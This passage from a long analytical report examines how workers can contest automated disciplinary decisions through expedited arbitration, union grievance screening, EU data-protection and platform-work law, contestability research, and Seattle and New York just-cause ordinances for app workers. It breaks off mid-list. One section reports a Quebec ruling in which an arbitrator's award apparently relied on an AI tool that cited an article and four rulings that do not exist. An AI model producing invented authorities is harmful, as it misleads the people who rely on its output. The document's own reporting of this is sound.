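Some employers and unions already use shorter procedures. The contract between the US Postal Service and the American Postal Workers Union sends suspensions of up to 14 days to expedited arbitration, where there are no transcripts or written briefs and the arbitrator must rule within 48 hours of the hearing. The ruling sets no precedent. Dismissals go to the ordinary procedure. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS) offers a similar expedited procedure for cases that raise no complex or unusual issues,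 if both sides agree to it.

Cutting briefs and long opinions would save most of the 90 days after a hearing, but it would not shorten the 155-day wait before it. That wait gets shorter only if arbitrators reserve hearing dates. Under Ontario law, either side can ask the government to appoint an arbitrator, who must begin the hearing within 21 days. Canada's railways and their unions maintain a standing arbitration office that hears several cases in one sitting, mostly on written statements that the two sides exchange in advance.

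This format suits a dispute over whether a video clip shows a phone. Both sides can send the footage beforehand, and the arbitrator can watch it, question the driver by video call and rule the same day. If an arbitrator heard ten such cases a day, each would cost about $236 at the California rate. The format is much less suitable for deciding whether the scoring system itself is reasonable, which may require experts and the vendor's records.

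On US railways, the National Mediation Board, a federal agency, pays the arbitrators who hear grievances, so neither side has to. NMB (2025) lists this arbitration among its three main programmes. For app workers, a public body could collect a levy from the platforms and pay arbitrators from it, which would stop any one company from paying the arbitrator directly.

Private arbitration providers have also handled thousands of similar claims at once, mostly from consumers. The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* describes a 2025 system in which a consumer pays at most $200 and the filing fee per case falls after the first 500. Of the cases that settled, 96% did so before the association appointed an arbitrator to decide the merits. Companies probably settle partly because each case that continues adds to their fees. A platform that had to pay for each appeal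 would have the same incentive to reopen accounts early when their closure was doubtful.

### Who gets to arbitration

A unionised worker's case goes to arbitration only if the union takes it there. In *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), a Kansas City meatpacking company had refused to take Benjamin Owens back after sick leave because he had high blood pressure. The union pursued his grievance and sent him to another doctor at its own expense. When that doctor's report was unfavourable, the union declined to go to arbitration. Owens sued, and a jury found for him.

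The Supreme Court reversed the verdict. A union breaches its duty only if its conduct is arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith, and a worker does not win merely by showing that the grievance had merit. The justices feared that if every worker could insist on arbitration, the cost would overwhelm the system and employers would stop trusting unions to settle grievances.

Law360's *2nd Circ. Skeptical Of Fired United Worker's Grievance Claim* describes an appeal argued in September 2026, in which a former United Airlines employee wanted to force arbitration after a Teamsters local declined to pursue his case. The judges suggested that the union had the right to decide whether to pursue it.

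The union's screening saves money and keeps weak cases away from arbitrators. It works less well for decisions made by software, because a steward who sees a confident report and a blurred clip may wrongly conclude that the case is hopeless. *Vaca* also forbids unions to handle grievances perfunctorily, so a union that dropped a dismissal grievance without asking for the footage might be at risk. A union that asked an expert and got a wrong answer would almost certainly be safe.

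Most US workers do not have even this protection. Only about one in ten belongs to a union, and in the private sector about 6% do.

Having a union may not be enough if someone else controls the supply of arbitrators. In 2025 President Trump issued two executive orders that ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies on national security grounds. *Aligning Federal Mediation and Conciliation’s Arbitration Services with Executive Orders* (Davis, 2026), a memo of 22 April 2026 by the general counsel of the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS), applied these orders to requests for arbitrators. According to Government Executive's *Unions accuse mediation agency of ‘doublespeak’ in updated lawsuit* (2026), FMCS would no longer appoint arbitrators for grievances at the agencies the orders named. For more than forty years it had sent a list of arbitrators without first asking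 whether the grievance could go to arbitration.

Government Executive (2026) reported that four unions, including the American Federation of Government Employees and the National Treasury Employees Union, sued in May. They relied on an FMCS regulation that committed the agency to honouring requests "whether joint or unilateral", and on a federal law requiring these contracts to let either side invoke arbitration. FMCS then changed the regulation so that it could make "limited threshold determinations" before issuing a list.

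FMCS maintains that examining contracts and laws to see whether a party is entitled to an arbitrator does not amount to deciding whether a dispute can go to arbitration. The unions reply that it does, and that Congress left that question to arbitrators. Their argument is persuasive on this point, although the court may still find that the executive orders had already removed the right to arbitration. Law360's *Federal Unions Urge Court To Scrap Arbitration Restrictions* reports that in October the unions asked a federal judge in Washington to overturn the limits. Later that month, Wagner (2026) reported in *Mediation agency finalizes rule allowing denial of arbitrator requests* that FMCS had adopted a final version of the rule, which union officials thought was better than the first but still took over the arbitrators' role.

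An app company could do much the same to its drivers without an executive order. If its terms let it decide which deactivations drivers can appeal, it can keep the hardest cases from the arbitrator by labeling them "fraud" or "safety". The arbitrator should therefore decide which cases are eligible.

### Whether the arbitrator may use AI

An arbitrator short of time might want an AI model to summarise the evidence or draft the award. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, decided on 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside the award of an arbitrator who had apparently relied on AI far too much.

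Some commentary, including *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026), calls the arbitrator a labour arbitrator, but the case was a private care home's claim against a public health authority, not a worker's grievance. The home sought about $1.2 million for a period when it had beds available but no residents. The agreement it claimed under resembled a collective agreement in that an association negotiated for the care homes and disputes had strict deadlines. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the home had missed a 90-day deadline by about two and a half years.

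The arbitrator cited an article and four rulings in support, none of which existed. They were the only authorities he cited in his own reasoning; the other citations appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments. Justice Martin Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had more likely than not handed part of his decision to an AI tool and failed to check the result. The judge ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

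The court also rejected the care home's argument that the arbitrator had got the law on deadlines wrong. Even if he had, a legal error would not have been enough to set the award aside. The court set it aside because the parties had chosen a particular person from a list of ten and were entitled to that person's own reasoning. Sheehan added that an award with a few bad citations, or one where AI had played a minor part, might stand.

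The ruling is only indirect authority for grievance arbitration. Canadian courts review labour awards for reasonableness, and Sheehan left open whether a reasonable decision could survive that review despite a similar breach. US law is even less settled. Mondaq's *From algorithms to awards* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a man asked a California federal court to cancel an award because the arbitrator had allegedly used AI to draft it. The court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction without deciding whether such use would justify cancelling an award.

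Sheehan's reasons vary in strength. He described computer programs as following a fixed logic towards a predetermined result, which poorly describes current language models. They can weigh long service against a serious offence, often well. His point about the parties' choice does not depend on how good the technology is, because an arbitrator who secretly let a brilliant colleague decide the case would break the same promise.

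Invented citations are also becoming a poor way to detect an arbitrator's over-reliance on AI, because better tools and routine checks remove them. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would spot over-reliance without these obvious errors. Probably nobody would, unless the arbitrator disclosed it. A union and employer could require disclosure in the contract and allow AI for transcripts, translation and searching a large file, while keeping findings of fact and the choice of penalty for the arbitrator.

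The parties could also agree to let an AI system decide. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* reports that the American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are decided on documents alone and fall below a set value. If the parties choose it knowingly, Sheehan's main objection no longer applies. For an automated warning worth an hour's pay, an AI decision the same afternoon may be better than a human one 14 months later.

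The old questions about neutrality would then apply to the system. The union would need an equal say in choosing the model and its instructions, and in deciding when to replace it. The union would also have to check who supplied the model, because if the same vendor had built the software that flagged the driver, both systems might misread the clip in the same way.

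## The right to contest automated decisions in European law and in research proposals

Most workers have no union to take their case to an arbitrator. In the European Union, three laws give some of them another way to challenge a decision that software made or influenced. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018, the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, and the Platform Work Directive lets app workers ask for a review.

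### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Dismissal and deactivation clearly qualify, while a single warning letter may not. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban, so a worker does not have to object before it applies.

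A company may still let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because regulators doubt that workers are free to refuse. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

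The company's own staff handle the challenge. They normally have a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. Article 22 doesn't specify the grounds on which a challenge should succeed or what the company must then do. A worker whose challenge is rejected or ignored can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR.

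The main limit of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It does not apply if a manager really considers the case, which is why the one driver Uber had interviewed lost in court in Amsterdam while the other three won.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article to let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament was still considering the wider package in August 2026. If this part passes, employers will find it easier to defend fully automated dismissals, though workers will keep the right to contest them.

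### Scores from outside firms

Two Court of Justice rulings on credit scoring have made Article 22 more useful. In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, a bank refused a woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated scores, and SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation if the bank's refusal had counted as the only decision.

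The same reasoning could apply to a driver-safety score that a manager almost always follows. The employer could then no longer avoid Article 22 by pointing to the manager's signature. It is less clear who would owe the driver an explanation. SCHUFA compiles its own data and sells the results, but a camera vendor usually processes footage on the employer's behalf, so the employer would have the main duty to explain.

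The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), sets out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

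A driver could get a similar explanation, for example that two fewer hard-braking events would have kept the score above 85. The Court linked this right to Article 22, because people cannot properly contest a decision they don't understand.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This resembles the compromise in *Detroit Edison*, where the company offered its aptitude tests to a psychologist chosen by the union. Under the European rule, the worker does not have to pay for an expert, but nobody on the worker's side sees the material before the regulator or court rules.

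Neither ruling decided whether the refusals were justified. The Austrian customer won the right to learn why she was refused a €10 phone contract, but the operator could still refuse her.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a "high-risk" AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include monitoring and evaluating workers and deciding on their promotion or dismissal.

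Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 still applies when a manager makes the final decision. Kowalski adds that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. A provider can decide that its system falls outside the category because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and scoring a worker's performance is profiling.

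Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and does not require anyone to reconsider the decision or provide a remedy for a bad one. A worker can use the explanation in another procedure, such as a dismissal claim in a labour court.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July the European Union postponed most duties concerning Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date did not change.

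Even so, the delay may weaken the right for now. The postponed articles include the one that defines high-risk systems, so an employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. A worker could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start to apply, the amended Act covers operators only if the design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, an employer that installed a scoring tool in 2025 might owe nobody an explanation until the vendor significantly redesigns it. Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

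### Reviews under the Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies that organise work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its main rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. They also apply when software only supports a human decision, so a platform cannot avoid them by having a manager make the final decision.

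Article 9 requires the platform to tell workers in writing, by their first working day, what it monitors, which types of decision its systems make or support, and the main parameters and their relative importance. It must also state the grounds for restricting, suspending or closing an account. The platform must give workers this information again before any change that affects their working conditions, so a driver should hear in advance if it lowers the braking limit behind its safety score. However, the Directive doesn't clearly require platforms to publish exact thresholds, and some may write only "low customer ratings".

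Article 10, on human oversight, requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. The staff who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to override them, and platforms may not punish staff for doing so. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. This rule goes further than most versions of just cause, because it seems to require a person's approval before software can suspend even a driver who appears drunk. A platform could comply by having a duty officer who answers within minutes.

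Article 11 sets out the review:

1. The worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and can discuss the facts with a contact person.
2. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes the account, or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
3. The worker, or a representative, can request a review. The platform must send a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks.
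4. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or offer compensation if it can't. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may include changing the system or no longer using it.

The platform conducts this review itself. Member states must also give workers access to impartial dispute resolution if the platform breaches the Directive, and courts must be able to order platforms to disclose evidence, including confidential information. Workers' representatives may use an expert in consultations about the systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate.

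National laws can make these rules more specific. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) describes a Czech draft that would give platforms 15 days to explain a decision and two months to pay compensation. Except for data protection breaches, the maximum fine would be three million koruna (roughly €120,000), which is a small amount for a large platform.

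### Who met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian article that draws on EUobserver reporting. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had complied with parts of the Directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

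Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, the day before the deadline, that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. A month earlier, the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, had called on the federal government to present one, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). EUobserver's report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), adds that unions fear some countries will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law.

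The delay matters because private parties normally can't sue each other under a directive until a state has put it into national law. A courier in Berlin therefore can't yet sue a platform for ignoring Article 11. The EU can take late governments to court, but this is slow. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delays in implementing another directive, which protects whistle-blowers.

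### Proposals from legal scholars

Before these laws existed, Danielle Citron, an American law professor, proposed in *Technological Due Process* (2008) a special procedure for automated decisions by government agencies. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, including one that denied health coverage to some cancer patients based on income limits that were not in the law.

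Citron argued that programmers were unintentionally making policy because they had to turn legal language into code. She proposed that every system keep an audit trail recording the facts and rules behind each decision, so that people could see what to dispute. Under her proposals, hearing officers would learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they had relied on the software. Agencies would publish their source code, test it on hypothetical cases, and would not automate decisions that call for discretion.

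She also argued that courts should count the benefit to later applicants when deciding whether an expert is worth the cost. US courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit, and an expert who examines the software in one person's food-stamp case will usually look too expensive. But if the expert finds a faulty rule, every later applicant benefits. The argument applies equally well to a dismissed driver whose camera misidentified an electric shaver as a phone.

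Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, also American law professors, extended the idea to private companies in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They classify ways of contesting a decision by whether the law spells out the procedure and whether it gives people a substantive right to a particular result. The table shows an example of each type.

| | Detailed procedure | Loosely defined procedure |
|---|---|---|
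| **No substantive standard** | US copyright takedowns: if a user objects, the website restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| **Substantive standard** | US credit card disputes: the law lists billing errors and sets deadlines | The EU "right to be forgotten": search engines remove results that are, for example, inadequate or irrelevant |

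Grievance arbitration combines a detailed procedure with a substantive standard, although just cause is much vaguer than a list of billing errors. Under the credit card rules, the bank also may not try to collect the disputed amount while it investigates. A similar safeguard would help workers by keeping their accounts open, or their wages paid, until the review is finished.

### Designing systems that people can challenge

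Researchers who design software have also asked what a system needs before anyone can dispute its output. Much of this work concerns public services and social media, but an early paper, *Designing Contestability* (2017) by Tad Hirsch and colleagues, described software that rated psychotherapists from recordings of their sessions. It proposed contestability as a principle for any system that evaluates human behaviour, and suggested that users should be able to trace how the system reached a rating.

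Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed the literature on contestable AI in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022) and found five recurring features: safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls that let users adjust a decision, explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let the people affected or outsiders examine the system. A camera system that flags drivers would, with these features, keep the longer footage around a flag, let the driver attach an explanation, and let the union search past flags.

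Such features do not guarantee that people feel fairly treated. In an online experiment published in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave participants an unfavourable content-moderation decision on social media. None of the appeal designs tested made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, the purpose of the moderation and its inconsistency. An appeal form can record such objections, but a reviewer who may only check whether the system applied its rule correctly cannot act on them.

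More recent research has tried to define contestability more precisely. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025), Catarina Moreira and colleagues complained that regulators demand contestability without clearly defining it, and proposed a scale with more than twenty criteria for measuring it. Timothée Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), and distinguished challenges in court from those outside it, and individual challenges from collective ones. Moreira's scale would help a union compare products before the employer buys one, but a system could score well on it while enforcing a target that few people could meet.

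### Comparison with just cause

The table compares each scheme with just cause. The last row places them in Kaminski and Urban's classification.

| | Just cause | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 | Platform Work Directive | Citron | Contestable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Rule and possible penalty, before the conduct | Use of automated decisions and the logic involved | None of its own | Main parameters and grounds for closing accounts | Rules and facts behind each decision | Explanation of how the system works |
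| Standard for a valid reason | Fair reason and proportionate penalty | None stated | None stated | Must not infringe the worker's rights | The benefits law itself | Left to the operator |
| Burden of proof | Employer proves the breach | Company shows it followed the GDPR | Not covered | Platform gives a reasoned reply | Hearing officer justifies relying on the software | Not covered |
| Access to evidence | Relevant records, through the union | Own data and an explanation | Explanation only | Written reasons; court-ordered disclosure | Audit trail and source code | Tools for examining the system |
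| Decider | Neutral arbitrator | Company, then regulator or court | Nobody | Platform, then an impartial body | Government hearing officer | Human reviewer, often the operator's |
| Remedy | Job, back pay, clean record | Not specified; compensation through the courts | Explanation | Correction or compensation | Correct decision | Depends on the operator |
| Collective route | Union brings the case | Non-profit group can represent people | None for workers | Representatives can request reviews and are consulted | Public comment on the rules | Sometimes part of the design process |
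| Type | Standard, detailed procedure | No standard, loose procedure | Gives no challenge | Weak standard, detailed procedure | Standard, detailed procedure | Varies |

The two European review procedures begin with the organisation that made the decision. A worker can go further, but probably needs a lawyer, a regulator with time, or a group willing to take the case. A human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted the French drivers' complaint that led to the Dutch fine on Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* dates the earliest incidents to 2018, eight years before the fine.

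In *A window of opportunity at risk*, Witzak (2026) argues that individual rights remain largely ineffective where workers are scattered and know much less than the platform. He wants governments to combine these rights with consultation rights and independent networks for workers. The Directive does some of this by requiring platforms to give workers a private channel for contacting each other.

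However, the directive's consultation rights depend on workers having representatives. Parekh and Bell explain in *EU Platform Work Directive* that Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app cannot have its own works council, the elected body that represents a workplace's employees. They expect companies in Ireland, where many platforms have no worker representatives, to inform workers directly. Those workers would learn about a new scoring system but have nobody to bargain over it for them.

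### What would make a decision wrong

Critics can object that most of these schemes provide for review without defining what would make a decision wrong. Suppose a platform closes accounts that average below 4.6 stars, and a courier averages 4.59. Under the Directive, the courier can learn the reason, talk to someone and get a written reply. The reviewer can check the average, find it correct and leave the account closed. An arbitrator would also ask whether the courier was warned and given a chance to improve, and whether losing the account is too harsh for a shortfall of 0.01 stars.

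The case against Uber supports the objection. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch regulator, as saying that a person should have reviewed the decisions first. The regulator did not have to decide whether the drivers had committed fraud or deserved their low ratings. Fines of this kind go to the state, so drivers must claim lost income separately.

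But the objection is too broad, because other laws often supply a standard. The GDPR requires companies to keep accurate data and correct mistakes, so a driver can challenge a record that wrongly shows a phone in his hand. Discrimination law also limits what a score may penalise. Simet and Bacciarelli recall that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts for missing work, even when they were ill or on strike.

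Employees have the strongest protection because most European countries require a valid reason for dismissal. In Germany, for example, an employee with more than six months' service can make the employer prove its reason in court, except in the smallest businesses. The employee can use an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act much as a union uses the records it requests for a grievance.

The gap is therefore widest for the self-employed, who generally fall outside dismissal law. Another part of the Directive is very important to them because it presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A courier who benefits from the presumption gains access to national dismissal law and the standard it sets, while one who is really self-employed has only the review.

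Even a review without a standard can correct factual mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third of the workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey can't show how many of the others were also innocent, or how many had broken an unreasonable rule.

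### Why a general right leaves the standard open

Defenders of a general right can reasonably reply that Article 22 of the GDPR applies to lending, welfare and hiring as well as dismissal, and that no single standard suits all of these decisions.

A bank does not owe anyone a loan. It forecasts whether applicants will repay, and a reasonable forecast is not wrong just because one rejected applicant would have repaid. In welfare, the statute determines who qualifies, so Citron could judge Colorado's 900 rules incorrect by comparing them with the statute. An employer with one vacancy and 200 applicants must reject 199 people, most of whom have done nothing wrong, so requiring just cause for each rejection would make no sense.

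Dismissal is different because the worker already has the job and usually faces an accusation about past conduct, which is either true or false. A legislator who tried to cover all four situations would probably choose a word as vague as "fair" and leave the courts to work out what it means in each field.

This defence works well for the GDPR, but less well for the Platform Work Directive, which covers a single kind of relationship. The Directive could have required a valid reason for closing an account. The obstacle was probably political, because EU governments must agree unanimously on laws that protect workers whose contracts end. The Directive needed only a qualified majority and, as Parekh and Bell recount, still took three attempts.

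A general right could also be more specific than Article 22. In any of these fields, a decision should be overturned if it relied on a factual error or departed from the organisation's own stated rule. A loan applicant mistaken for someone of the same name could then demand a new decision, as could a job candidate whose degree the software misread. These two grounds would not help the courier with 4.59 stars, because the average is correct and the platform followed its rule. Helping the courier requires a standard written for work, which Article 88 of the GDPR already allows. It lets member states, or employers and unions through collective agreements, adopt more specific rules on the use of employees' data, including for dismissal.

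## City and state laws that require just cause to cut off app workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives app workers a review when a platform closes their account, but no clear test of whether the closure was wrong. Seattle and New York City have written such a test into law, based mostly on just cause. Their laws protect people who have no union contract, and app companies have sued both cities.

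### Seattle's six duties

Seattle's ordinance dates from 2023, and the city has enforced parts of it since January 2025. It covers delivery and shopping apps such as Uber Eats and Instacart, but not ride-hailing, which state law regulates. The Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling, reprints the main section. Before a company deactivates a worker, it must, in paraphrase:

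1. have a written policy that is specific enough for the worker to understand what counts as a violation and how to avoid it;
2. make sure that the policy is "reasonably related" to its safe and efficient operations;
3. investigate fairly and objectively;
4. show by a preponderance of the evidence that the violation happened;
5. apply the rule and the penalty consistently;
6. choose a penalty that reasonably relates to the offence and allows for mitigating circumstances, such as the worker's past record.

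This is close to Daugherty's seven questions, but it doesn't require progressive discipline or provide for an arbitrator. The worker appeals to the company first and can also sue.

The ordinance lists eight kinds of policy that fail the "reasonably related" test. A company may not deactivate people for declining offers, working too few hours, or talking to the press about their pay. It also may not deactivate anyone "based solely on a quantitative metric derived from aggregate customer ratings", so the courier whose average is 4.59 when the limit is 4.6 would win in Seattle if that average were the only reason for the deactivation.

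The word "solely" makes this ban easy to get around. The court noted that a company may still act if it also reviews the comments customers left with their ratings. But the company would then have to name the rule the courier broke and prove the breach. Three comments about cold food would not prove much, since the restaurant may have been slow. The duty to prove a violation probably protects couriers better than the ban on ratings does.

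An exception for egregious misconduct lets the company deactivate a worker at once and investigate afterwards, normally within 14 days. It covers conduct that endangers someone's physical safety, intentionally causes economic harm, or is threatening, harassing or abusive. Traffic offences and collisions count only if the worker has had more than three in three years.

### Whether a written policy is speech

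Uber and Instacart challenged the ordinance's requirement to write down a reasonable policy, but not its ban on unwarranted deactivations. They argued that the requirement forced them to speak in violation of the First Amendment and that the word "reasonable" was too vague. A district judge refused to block the ordinance, and the Ninth Circuit agreed with her on 4 March 2026.

Judge Clifton, writing for the majority, held that the ordinance regulates conduct, the closing of accounts, and affects speech only incidentally, as when a law against racial discrimination in hiring forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. He compared the written policy to an employee handbook and noted that the companies may add a statement that they disagree with the city. Even if the policy were speech, he thought it would be commercial speech, which the government has more room to regulate.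 He also found the wording clear enough, because "reasonable" is a common legal standard and the eight examples explain it.

Judge Bennett agreed with the majority about the wording but dissented on speech. To write the policy, a company must decide how to balance safety against efficiency, and he considered that decision an opinion, probably a controversial one. He also noted that the city's labour office can already fine companies over their written policies but cannot enforce the ban on unwarranted deactivations until June 2027. In his view, this meant that the city could punish only the speech violation for 29 months. He would have sent the case back to the district judge for a fuller analysis.

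The majority's answer on timing is convincing. Workers can already sue over any breach of the ordinance, including an unwarranted deactivation, so the ban is enforceable now. Bennett's view would also create problems for other laws, because every version of just cause requires notice. If making companies tell workers the rules counted as compelling opinion, many ordinary workplace laws could be challenged on the same grounds.

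The ruling has not yet changed much for Uber and Instacart because the city had agreed to a stay for the companies that sued, which lasts until the appeals end. The two companies asked the court to reconsider the ruling, and Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* reports that the city opposed the request.

### New York's Local Law 52

New York's law covers drivers for high-volume ride-hailing companies, which in practice means Uber and Lyft. The City Council passed it in December 2025 by 40 votes to 7, and Mayor Eric Adams vetoed it on his last day in office. The new Council passed it again in January by 46 to 5, according to Documented's *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards* (2026). The law was due to take effect on 28 July 2026.

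The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) explains how the city meant to apply its just cause law for app workers. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the administrative code* (2026) gives more detail. This bill would put the same scheme into state law under the same section numbers, though its wording may differ from the city's in places.

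After a 30-day probation period, a company could deactivate a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason, or because another law required it. It would have to give drivers a written progressive discipline policy and follow it, and it could not count discipline more than a year old. Before deactivating a driver, it would have to give 14 days' notice with precise reasons, including the date and time of any trip at issue. In a dispute, the company would have to prove just cause by a preponderance of the evidence.

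The driver would also receive records, including driving data, customer comments with passengers' details removed, and anonymised figures on how the company had penalised other drivers for similar conduct over the past year. A union normally has to request comparisons like these, and often has to argue for them. The company could withhold trade secrets and fraud-detection methods, but would have to log what it withheld.

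The law would have let companies choose their own conduct standards, such as a minimum rating. A person deciding an appeal would still have considered whether the standard was reasonably related to safe and efficient service, whether the company had trained the driver, and whether deactivation was a reasonable response.

The proposed rules also address what should happen when an employer had a good reason but skipped a step, a question on which arbitrators disagree. If the company's only fault was a late or incomplete notice, and it later sent a proper one, the driver would get $500 but would not get the account back. That is sensible for a paperwork error. But a company that had never used progressive discipline could not show just cause except in cases of egregious misconduct.

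### Who would decide

A driver could first try to settle the matter with the company, which would have 15 days to do so. The driver could then either complain to the city or bring a private claim. If the city took up the complaint, it would bring the case before its own administrative trial office, and the driver could win reinstatement and back pay, including lost tips.

Private claims are less promising because the law would not override the arbitration clauses that Uber and Lyft put in their contracts with drivers. The city therefore expected virtually all of these claims to go to arbitration services that the companies had chosen. The arbitrator would have to apply just cause, which makes these cases better for workers than most employer-imposed arbitration. But drivers would have no union to offset the advantage the company has from appearing regularly before these arbitrators.

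An opinion article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, puts the cost of the city's planned enforcement office at $73.4 million. That would cover arbitrators' fees for about 7,800 cases at $9,450 each, the earlier estimate for a California arbitrator. The comparison is rough because the office would also have investigated complaints and represented the public, but Adams's complaint about a costly bureaucracy was fair.

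### The reach back to 2019

Drivers who had lost their accounts between 28 July 2019 and 27 July 2026 could also have asked to be reinstated. The company would have had 30 days to reinstate a driver or explain in detail why it had just cause. If it was not taking on new drivers, it could have used a waiting list. Drivers in these older cases would not have received back pay. Parameter, a stock-news site, reported from court filings that more than 12,000 drivers could have applied.

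The fear that this provision might force companies to take drivers back solely because they had not received the new advance notice seems exaggerated. *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law* (Wiessner, 2026) raises that possibility, but the state bill's list of factors for old cases omits the 14-day advance notice, progressive discipline, and the quality of the investigation. The listed factors concern whether the driver knew the rule, broke it, and deserved to lose the account.

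Missing records are a more serious problem. A company might have removed a driver in 2020 after a passenger reported an assault, then deleted the file under its normal policy. The proposed rules would have required the decider to consider the deletion, but the company would still have had the burden of proof. A fixed cut-off of two or three years would have avoided most of these cases.

### Whether the law protects dangerous drivers

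Uber and Lyft sued in June 2026 and centred their case on passenger safety. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Uber argued that the law would protect drivers whose behaviour is dangerous, threatening or otherwise inappropriate, and would irreparably damage its reputation. BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026) reports that Lyft made much the same claim.

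Their main worry was that a company would have to keep sending passengers to a driver for 14 days after deciding to remove them. According to Quartz (2026), Uber thought drivers could use that time to retaliate against people who had complained about them. Uber also objected to having to prove its case in what it called a "kangaroo court".

The companies have reason to be cautious about waiting for proof before they deactivate a driver. By June 2026, Uber faced more than 3,500 lawsuits in federal court over alleged sexual misconduct by its drivers. Often the passenger is the only witness, and the driver may harm someone else while the company waits for proof. The companies also say that safety and fraud account for more than 92% of their deactivations, according to Ground News' *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law*.

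The city's answer is that neither the law nor its rules would make a company keep offering trips to a driver who poses a risk of harm. The proposed rules let a company remove a driver without advance notice in three situations:

- another law requires it, and the company could not have foreseen this 14 days earlier;
- the driver committed egregious misconduct, shared the account, repeatedly committed fraud, or did something too outrageous for discipline to correct;
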